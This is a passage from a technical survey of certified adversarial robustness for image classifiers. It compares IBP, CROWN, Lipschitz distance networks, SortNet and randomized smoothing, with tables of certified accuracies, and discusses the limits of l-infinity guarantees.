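IBP's advantage depends on the radius. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) reports these certified accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network trained at several radii.

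| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% |

The main puzzle is why tight bounds do badly at large radii. Jovanović and colleagues give a simple reason to think the problem lies in the training. For any given weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the highest certified accuracy possible with hBox is at least as high as with IBP. Yet training with hBox gave worse results, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

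### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. One is that some of these bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, a network with an input x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w might output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, its smallest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds the neuron from below by either 0 or x + w, depending on which end of the neuron's input range is further from zero. At w = −0.01 it uses 0, and the bound on the output is 1. At w = 0.01 it uses x + w, and the bound is 0.01. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this drop. IBP gives a bound of 1 on both sides.

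CROWN is looser than IBP here only because of the lines chosen for it. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, 2021) reports a proof that, with suitable lines, CROWN is always tighter than IBP.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient. The IBP bound is then piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and the Wong–Kolter relaxation use the slope u/(u − l), in which both l and u depend on δ. Every layer multiplies and divides such expressions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula allows a degree of up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Because the Wong–Kolter bound is continuous, they attribute its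 poor results to sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues measured the roughness of the loss as the training radius grew from 0 to 8/255, recording how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed between steps. The Wong–Kolter relaxation started with a lower loss than IBP (0.85 against 1.64), but its loss surface was much rougher, and IBP had the lower loss by the end. They trace the difference to the lines that bound each ReLU. IBP uses horizontal lines, so its final bound is flat with respect to the pixels and has no slope that could change with the weights.

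To test this, they designed a relaxation that takes one gradient step to tighten the slopes of the lower lines, which also sets many of the slopes to zero. With this relaxation, the same small network reached a certified accuracy of 50.58% at 2/255 and 30.30% at 8/255, close to the best method at the smaller radius and higher than all three at the larger one.

The standard CROWN-IBP schedule, which gradually moves to plain IBP, is consistent with the same explanation. At 8/255 it reaches 33.06% certified accuracy, compared with 26.66% for training that stays with the tighter bound. At 2/255 staying with the tighter bound does better, reaching 53.78% compared with 47.74% for the standard schedule.

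The comparison of five relaxations can't separate the effects of jumps, sensitivity and tightness. CROWN-IBP has both unfavourable properties and the Wong–Kolter relaxation has only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better in all six of Jovanović and colleagues' main comparisons, at radii of 0.3 and 8/255. It did worse on digits at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of jumps in a more controlled experiment. They trained a digit network with IBP but widened each interval by 1.5 at both ends before every ReLU, which lowered certified accuracy from 86.8% to 77.3%. They then widened the intervals by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds moved. With few jumps, the tighter intervals raised certified accuracy to 79.6%. With a thousand times as many, training failed and certified accuracy was 11.3%, about chance level. Jumps can therefore outweigh tightness, although nobody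 has shown that CROWN's jumps are frequent enough to do so.

### How IBP training changes the weights

A smooth loss helps little if the bounds stay loose. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain how training tightens them in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Suppose an input x reaches an output through two hidden neurons, which contribute 3x and −2x. If x moves by 0.1, the output moves by 0.1, but IBP adds the absolute values and allows 0.5. They call the ratio of the true range to the IBP range the tightness, which is 0.2 here. If the contributions were 3x and 2x, both ranges would be 0.5 and the tightness would be 1.

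For networks without ReLUs, the intervals are provably exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. With random weights and 500 hidden neurons, the true range is on average about 5.6% of the IBP range, and the ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. Under certain conditions, reducing the IBP loss provably increases tightness.

The sign condition restricts what a network can compute. Suppose two pixels feed two outputs, "cat" and "dog", through the same hidden neurons, with no weight equal to zero. If brightening the first pixel raises both outputs, then brightening the second can't raise one without raising the other. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be set independently in such a network. Setting weights to zero relaxes the condition but removes connections. Lyu also observed that most neurons die during IBP training, meaning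 that they output zero.

Mao and colleagues apply the measure to ReLU networks by computing it for very small changes to each image. The table gives their results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT combines attacks with a tighter relaxation and uses no intervals. Its accuracies come from earlier work.

| Training | 2/255: tightness | Clean | Certified | 8/255: tightness | Clean | Certified |
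|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. These methods differ in other ways, but the same pattern appears within SABR alone, which computes intervals for a small box inside the ball. Shrinking that box at 2/255 lowered tightness and raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose until tightness fell below about 0.5.

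A network doesn't need tight intervals to be certifiable at a small radius, because a strong verifier can make up for looser ones. At 8/255, however, the networks with almost exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy, but their clean accuracy is lower.

Widening the network eases the restriction. Doubling the width of the usual seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28% and its clean accuracy from 79.24% to 79.89%. Adding more layers did not help. With IBP training, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks.

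### What intervals cannot express

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives loose bounds for some functions however the weights are set. One such function is |x|, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so IBP gives an upper bound of 1 for the sum. The true maximum is 0.5, because only one of the neurons can be positive at a time.

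Every other ReLU network that computes |x| also has this problem on some interval. On a very small interval from −t to t, IBP computes how far each neuron's value can rise above and fall below its value at x = 0. For the input, the rise over the whole interval is the sum of the rises over the left and right halves, and likewise for the fall. Linear layers preserve this property because they only add up rises and falls. A ReLU preserves it too, because on such a small interval it either keeps both amounts, sets both to zero or keeps only the rise. Since |x| rises by t on each half, the IBP upper bound over the whole interval is at least 2t, twice the true maximum.

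Adding neurons can make the IBP error for |x| arbitrarily small. A network can divide the range of |x| from 0 to 1 into N equal slices, compute the left and right branches separately in each slice, add them and cap the sum at the slice's height. The cap stops IBP from counting a full slice twice, so the error on any interval within −1 to 1 is at most 1/(2N). With N = 2, the upper bound is exact for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but it is 0.5 instead of 0.25 for the interval from −0.25 to 0.25.

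Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Baader and others that IBP-certified networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that IBP can't prove. The theorems are compatible because one can always build a larger network to reach a given precision, but IBP will still be unable to prove some true robustness claim about it. Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. For any radius α below 1, Mirman and colleagues construct on the order of 1/α points that are 2 apart, so their balls of radius α don't overlap. No such network can classify all these points with robustness that IBP can prove.

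The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on |x| with the original two neurons. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the neurons' upper lines are 0.5x + 0.25 and −0.5x + 0.25, which sum to 0.5, and their lower bounds of zero give the correct minimum. The same calculation works on every other input interval. At least for this function, expressiveness is therefore no reason to prefer interval bounds, which makes their success in training more puzzling.

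### Smoothing the loss

If rough losses are the obstacle, smoothing them should make tight bounds useful. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random changes to the weights. They prove that this turns jumps in the loss into slopes and makes local dips shallower. On one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

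Their most faithful version, PGPE, never computes a gradient. It draws a random change to the weights, measures the loss after adding it and after subtracting it, and repeats this for 128 random changes. It then moves the weights towards the sides with lower loss. The table gives certified accuracy for networks with 5,200 to 6,800 weights, all checked with the same complete verifier. (Balauca and colleagues use DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN.)

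| Test | IBP, gradient | CROWN, gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row. At 8/255, however, it does so only because IBP gets much worse, since 128 directions are too few to estimate the gradient well for thousands of weights. The PGPE runs, unlike the gradient runs, also started from adversarially trained networks, which may explain part of CROWN's gains. The largest gain came on a digit network with only 1,100 weights, where CROWN rose from 68.47% to 85.00%, above the 82.46% of ordinary IBP training.

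For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues use a method called RGS, which averages ordinary gradients taken at two randomly shifted settings of the weights. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Weights | Training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281,000 | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| 281,000 | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| 281,000 | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
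| 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| 1.25 million | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |

CROWN with RGS beats MTL-IBP at both network sizes, by 3 points of certified accuracy on the larger network. On the smaller one, it beats IBP by 9.55 points, but only 1.75 of those come from smoothing, as CROWN was already well ahead without it. RGS also can't detect jumps, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. In the network with a single weight, the gradient of CROWN's bound is 0 on one side of the drop and 1 on the other, and averaging these values doesn't show that the bound fell by 1. The gains from RGS are therefore weak evidence that jumps were the problem.

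Training the smaller network with RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. Much of that time comes from CROWN itself, since RGS only doubles CROWN's training time. Because training takes so long, Balauca and colleagues could not train the usual seven-layer network with 17 million weights, on which MTL-IBP certifies more than 63%.

At 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25% on the smaller network, against 29.12% for IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require the strong restrictions that IBP places on the weights, and say it is unknown whether roughness fully explains why looser bounds train better networks. But when they started CROWN with RGS from the IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.25%, with slightly better clean accuracy. Good weights for the tight bound therefore exist even at this radius, but training from scratch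 fails to find them. This suggests that optimisation is the main obstacle, although the roles of jumps, sensitivity and IBP's restrictions on the weights remain unsettled.

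## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

The certified networks described so far use ordinary ReLU layers, and a verifier has to bound their neurons to prove robustness. Lipschitz networks avoid this step because their design limits how fast the outputs can change. Randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier, avoids it by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

### A neuron that measures distance

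A function is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm if moving the input by ε never moves any output by more than ε. Ordinary neurons rarely have this property, since a weighted sum can shift by ε Σ_i |w_i|. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖_inf + b = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

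If x = (0.5, 0.2) and w = (0.1, 0.9), the absolute differences between their coordinates are 0.4 and 0.7, so the output is 0.7 + b. If an attacker moves each coordinate of x by at most 0.03, each difference changes by at most 0.03, and the largest stays between 0.67 and 0.73. The output therefore changes by at most 0.03, and the same bound holds for any number of inputs.

Stacking such neurons in layers preserves the property. If the image moves by at most ε, so does every output of the first layer. These outputs are the second layer's input, so its outputs also move by at most ε, and so on up to the logits.

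The certificate follows directly. An attack can lower the true logit by at most ε and raise any other logit by at most ε, so the margin falls by at most 2ε. The network is robust at an image if

z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i > 2ε.

At 8/255 the margin has to exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes one forward pass.

### Why weighted sums fall short

Ordinary layers are also 1-Lipschitz if Σ_i |w_i| is at most 1 in every neuron. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks fail at very simple tasks.

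Suppose an image has d pixels, each 0 or 1, and the network must decide whether any pixel is 1. Any two different images are at l-infinity distance 1, so a classifier could be robust at radius 1/2. In a neuron with Σ_i |w_i| ≤ 1, switching on pixel i of a blank image changes the output by at most |w_i|. These changes sum to at most 1 over all d pixels, and later layers of the same type cannot increase that sum. At least one pixel therefore changes the output by no more than 1/d, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.00016 for 3,072 pixels.

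A single distance neuron solves this task. If b and every w_i equal −c, for a large number c, the neuron outputs the largest pixel value, which is 0 for a blank image and 1 for any other.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) also shows that two layers of distance neurons can compute the nearest-image classifier from the proof by Yang and colleagues. The first layer has one neuron per training image, with that image as w. The second layer scores each class by the negative of the distance from the input to that class's nearest training image. Such a network is perfectly robust at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the guarantee again doesn't extend to new images.

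### Training difficulties

The maximum depends on one coordinate at a time, so nearly all weights have a zero gradient. When Zhang and colleagues trained a distance network directly, fewer than 1% of the weights changed in an epoch. During training they therefore replaced the maximum with

( Σ_i |x_i − w_i|^p )^(1/p),

which involves every coordinate and approaches the maximum as p grows. They began with p = 8, raised it to 1,000 and finished with the true maximum. The network had a certified accuracy of 33.30% at 8/255, about the same as the best ReLU networks of the time.

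The later *Boosting* paper traced this modest score to the replacement. With a finite p, a layer with d inputs can magnify a change by up to d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the layers together can magnify it by

(3072 × 5120^5)^(1/8) ≈ 568.

The training loss increased each margin only up to a fixed threshold. Early in training, the network could reach this threshold by magnifying small differences. As p rose, it lost this ability and the margins shrank, leaving only 1.62% of training images above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues instead started with cross-entropy, which continues to increase the margins, and gradually shifted to a threshold loss that excludes misclassified images. The same network then reached 40.06% certified accuracy.

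### SortNet

SortNet, introduced in the 2022 paper, uses the smaller values as well as the largest. Each neuron computes |x_i + b_i| for every input, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the Lipschitz bound because the k-th largest value cannot change by more than ε if no individual value does.

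In the practical version, the k-th largest value has the fixed weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). With ρ = 0.2 and values of 5, 3 and 1, the output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.032 × 1 = 4.512. Training can avoid sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest one left. The average result is the same, because the k-th largest value is selected only when it is kept and all larger ones are dropped, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1).

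The table compares Lipschitz networks with ReLU networks from certified training on CIFAR-10. The retuned results are those of Kaulen and colleagues.

| Network | 2/255: clean | Certified | 8/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| ReLU, IBP retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| ReLU, MTL-IBP retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
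| l-infinity-distance network | 60.61% | 54.12% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 65.96% | 56.67% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 8/255, both Lipschitz networks are about five percentage points ahead of the ReLU networks. SortNet's lead over the distance network is doubtful, because SortNet's 40.39% is the best of eight runs, while the distance network's 40.06% is a median. SortNet's median is 40.08%.

At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost eight points below MTL-IBP's. A better verifier couldn't close this gap, since SortNet's accuracy under 100-step PGD is only 57.03%. One likely reason for the gap is that the network must be 1-Lipschitz everywhere, including at inputs that look nothing like photographs. Its layers are also fully connected, and Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions might suit images better. But certifying the whole test set took eight seconds, whereas complete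 verifiers are often allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

### Generated training images

Generated images help Lipschitz networks too, as well as greatly improving adversarial training. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, used up to ten million images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each epoch, 70% of the images were generated. The table shows results at 8/255.

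| Network | Original images: clean | Certified | With generated images: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-distance network | 57.19% | 34.00% | 62.02% | 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.38% | 39.72% | 53.29% | 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | 54.81% | 36.50% | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The best result is 1.39 points above the original SortNet score. Without dropout, a SortNet neuron uses only the largest value, so the best-scoring network is in effect a distance network trained with SortNet's recipe. The distance network in the first row stayed about six points below its published accuracy on the original images. The training recipe therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of neuron, though each figure comes from a single run.

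The gains from generated images level off early. The network in the last row reached 41.76% with one million generated images and 41.78% with ten million, whereas adversarial training kept improving well beyond one million. On CIFAR-100, where SortNet overfits more, generated images raised certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28%.

Training with ten million generated images lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 35.95% to 0% and raised its clean accuracy from 54.68% to 95.09%. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the method cannot benefit from generated data. But ordinary training also produces high clean accuracy with no robustness, so the robust part of the loss may have stopped working at settings chosen for a smaller dataset.

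### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave randomized smoothing its standard form in 2019. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the procedure for one image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classify a small number of such copies, and note the most common class.
2. Classify many more noisy copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
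3. Compute a lower bound p on the class's true share of the vote. The bound may be wrong with a small probability, such as 0.001.
4. If p exceeds 1/2, certify the l2 (Euclidean) radius R = σ · Φ^(−1)(p), where Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The formula holds even for the worst classifier that could have produced this vote, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, at a distance R from the image. A noisy copy of the image falls on the correct side of this boundary with probability Φ(R/σ). This probability equals p, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p). An attack shorter than R leaves the image on the correct side, so the class keeps more than half of the vote. For example, if σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

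The proof applies to the vote, not the original classifier, and is only probabilistic. With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. The classifier also usually needs training on noisy images, which can lower clean accuracy.

Lin and colleagues avoid the many forward passes by treating the network's features as linear around the image, which lets them estimate the vote from one pass. They report nearly ten times less computation on ordinary hardware. But the approximation assumes small noise, and noise with σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a Euclidean length of about 14. If the approximation overestimates the vote share, the certificate may be false.

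### Converting the radius to l-infinity

An l2 certificate covers an l-infinity ball only if it reaches the corners of the cube. A corner differs from the centre by ε in all d coordinates, so its distance is

√(d · ε²) = ε√d.

For CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55.4. A radius of 8/255 therefore requires R ≥ 1.74, and 2/255 requires R ≥ 0.43.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound of p = 0.99993, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 3.81 = 0.95. This is enough for 2/255 but far below the 1.74 needed for 8/255. Reaching 1.74 at this noise level would take a unanimous vote of about four trillion copies.

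More noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. The table shows the lower bound on the vote share that each radius requires.

| σ | Largest l2 radius with 100,000 copies | Share needed at 2/255 | Share needed at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 95.9% | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 80.8% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 66.8% | 95.9% |

Noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation equal to the full range of colour values and hides the image almost completely. The best smoothing result that Zhang and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 62.6% certified accuracy, close to that of MTL-IBP. At 8/255 the best is 25.2%, well below plain IBP.

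Newer classifiers do better at the small radius. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used a diffusion model to classify noisy images and reached over 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5. That guarantee includes every l-infinity perturbation of up to 2/255, and the accuracy exceeds the best certified by ReLU networks at 2/255, though the ReLU certificates do not depend on sampling.

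### The dimension barrier

Converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius divides it by √d. Three papers from 2020 largely rule out finding another noise distribution that works better against l-infinity attacks.

A certificate based only on the vote share has to allow for a classifier that uses only an image's average colour value. Independent noise with σ = 0.25 moves the average of 3,072 values by about 0.25/55.4, or 1.15 brightness levels. An attacker who raises every value by 8 levels moves the average by 8, about seven standard deviations. The vote could then be nearly unanimous for one class before the attack and for another after it.

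*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), by Greg Yang and others, proves that no smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote can certify useful accuracy at an l-infinity radius of order 1/√d. The value of 1/√d is about 4.6 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and about 0.7 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. These figures are rough because the theorem gives how the threshold scales with d, not its exact value.

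Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) show in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of noise distributions applied independently and identically to each coordinate, the certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. Uniform noise from a cube, which has the same shape as the l-infinity ball, gives a certifiable radius that shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/d. Avrim Blum and colleagues found the same 1/√d barrier that year.

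Wu and colleagues extended the limit in 2021 to any continuous noise that is symmetric around zero, even if its coordinates depend on each other. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives their upper bound on the l2 radius as 5/√d times the length that nearly all noise vectors stay within. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ, not far above the 3.81σ that a unanimous vote gives in the example.

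### Possible ways round

The theorem about vote shares does not rule out methods that measure more than the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes one that computes many statistics of the classifier's output, but it is 100 times slower than using the vote share alone. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling, which adds information from a second noise distribution, and methods that reduce the number of input dimensions, on the assumption that natural images fill only a small part of the input space. Dual randomized smoothing splits each image into two smaller ones and smooths them separately, but its guarantee is for l2 attacks.

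The survey found little work on overcoming the barrier compared with the theory describing it. In 2024, Altstidl and colleagues left smoothing out of their experiments, partly because it had not achieved considerable l-infinity robustness. De Palma wrote in 2026 that smoothing and Lipschitz bounds work best against l2 attacks. The dimension barrier explains this for smoothing. Distance networks and SortNet are exceptions among Lipschitz methods, and they have the highest certified accuracies at 8/255 of all the methods compared here.

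## What an l-infinity guarantee does not cover

A certificate at 8/255 guarantees that no attack, including one not yet invented, can change the network's classification of a particular image by altering each pixel value by at most 8/255. It does not cover attacks that change any pixel value by more than that, or the unverified images that a deployed network has to classify.

### Balls of different shapes

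The l-infinity norm, the largest change to any colour value, is only one way to measure the size of a change. Many papers limit the Euclidean (l2) norm instead, and some limit the l1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Typical radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for l2 and 2000/255 (about 7.84) for l1. The table gives the size of four changes to a CIFAR-10 image in all three norms.

| Change | l-infinity (limit 0.031) | l2 (limit 0.5) | l1 (limit 7.84) |
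|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8 levels | 0.031, inside | 1.74, outside | 96.4, outside |
| All 3,072 values by 2 levels | 0.008, inside | 0.43, inside | 24.1, outside |
| One value by 120 levels | 0.47, outside | 0.47, inside | 0.47, inside |
| Ten values by 150 levels | 0.59, outside | 1.86, outside | 5.9, inside |

The l2 ball extends much further than the cube along each axis, where only one colour value changes, though it doesn't reach the cube's corners. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of 8/255, a sixteenth of the usual 0.5.

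### Robustness to one norm at the expense of another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that on some problems no classifier can be robust to both l-infinity and l1 attacks. They use an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small l-infinity attack can make thousands of weak features look like the other class but cannot flip the one strong feature. An l1 attack of radius 2 can flip the strong feature, but the same radius spread over 10,000 weak features would move each by only 0.0002.

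A positive example after the l-infinity attack has exactly the same distribution as a negative example after the l1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually points to the positive class and the weak features to the negative class. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer also reaches that total.

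The earlier objection to this problem also applies here, because the l-infinity attack moves inputs to where the other label is more likely. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They also trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 1,000 images, with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 7.84.

| Training attack | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Both |
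|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column shows the percentage of images classified correctly under both attacks. The l-infinity network loses most of its robustness when the norm changes, while the l1 network keeps much more. Training on both attacks recovers most of the loss. A network that matched each single-attack network against the attack it was trained on could score at most 66.2% in the last column, so the conflict between the two kinds of robustness lowers the score by about five points. Training on both also takes 30 attack steps per update instead of ten, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

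Handwritten digits were harder. A network trained at l-infinity radius 0.3 was 78.1% accurate against PGD in the l2 norm, but only 14.0% accurate against an attack that uses no gradients. The threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues had found cause this gap. An l2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold of 0.3, but the filter's gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to change. Even networks trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together learned such thresholds, and the best of them stayed correct under all three attacks on only 52.4% of digits.

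Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one or more of several specialised networks. It correctly classifies 18.23% of CIFAR-100 images under all of the paper's l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, compared with 15.21% for MSD, the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).

### A test with 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides the three norms, the attacks included colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG-compressed images. For each attack, it reported a network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on exactly that attack.

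The best average score was 67.76, from a network trained on all three norms with additional data. No network scored above 3.30 on its worst attack, so a specialist trained against that attack was at least 30 times as accurate. A specialist cannot be more than 100% accurate, so every network was at most 3.3% accurate against its worst attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Attacks that displace pixels were generally the hardest, and no network scored above 38.48 on elastic distortions.

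Dai and colleagues also measured how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and another of nearly the same difficulty, such as one with a slightly larger radius. The network with the best average score was more than four times as sensitive to such changes as the runner-up. A network can therefore do well at its training radius but much worse just beyond it.

The remedies that work for l-infinity attacks helped less here. In separate experiments, a million generated training images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst score. Larger networks generally scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they fitted the training attacks too closely.

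### Rotations, patches and corruptions

Rotating or shifting a picture doesn't change its content to a viewer, but it can turn a black pixel white where an edge has moved. Tramèr and Boneh searched all rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Their network trained against l-infinity attacks was about 9% accurate under this search, little better than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts was about 83% accurate under the same search, but 0% accurate under l-infinity attack.

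Training on both rotation and l-infinity attacks gave 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could also mix them, for example by using half the rotation and half the l-infinity radius. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes had less effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Training against a list of attacks can therefore leave a network vulnerable to combinations of them.

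An l-infinity guarantee also does not cover patches, which change a few pixels by large amounts. A five-by-five-pixel patch alters only 75 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, but it can change each by up to 255 levels, about 32 times the usual radius. Such attacks also work on physical objects. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists patches that made a vision system read stop signs as speed limits, and printed glasses that fooled face recognition.

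Common corruptions such as blur can occur without an attacker. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 of 255 levels takes it outside the 8/255 ball, so a guarantee for that ball does not cover the change. Tramèr and Boneh cite two studies in which no classifier was the most accurate under every common corruption tested.

Mangal and colleagues reply that norm-based methods are a starting point for these wider problems. For example, one can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the angle instead of the pixels. They doubt that anyone can formally define the set of all images that look the same to people. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool it too. On this view, robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement. The measurements above are compatible with that, but they also show that meeting the requirement in one norm can do little for robustness in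 the others.

### From test images to new ones

AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84% at 8/255 is based on proofs about individual test images. A new image has no such proof until someone runs the verifier on it, and even then its true label is unknown.

The test result does support a statistical statement. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a network's certified accuracy over the whole distribution of images is v, then its expected accuracy is at least v whatever an attacker does within the radius. Their proof assumes that the true label stays the same throughout each ball, which the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found to fail for some images. A test set only estimates v, but Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With 10,000 images, the estimate exceeds v by more than

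√( ln(100) / (2 · 10,000) ) ≈ 0.015

with a probability of at most 1%. One can therefore be 99% confident that v is at least 34.3%.

This calculation requires independent test images that were not used to design the network. Many researchers break that condition by tuning their settings on the test set. New images must also come from the same distribution as the test images, so the result doesn't apply to images from another camera or to different kinds of picture.

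### Running the verifier on incoming images

A deployed system can run the verifier on every image it receives and withhold its answer when the proof fails, as Wong and Kolter proposed. A successful proof shows that no attack within the radius changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original image. A network that answers "cat" for every image passes every check, but is only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

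The check also rejects many correct answers. The AD-CERT network classifies 53.69% of unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier certifies 35.84%. The system would therefore withhold about a third of its correct answers even without an attack.

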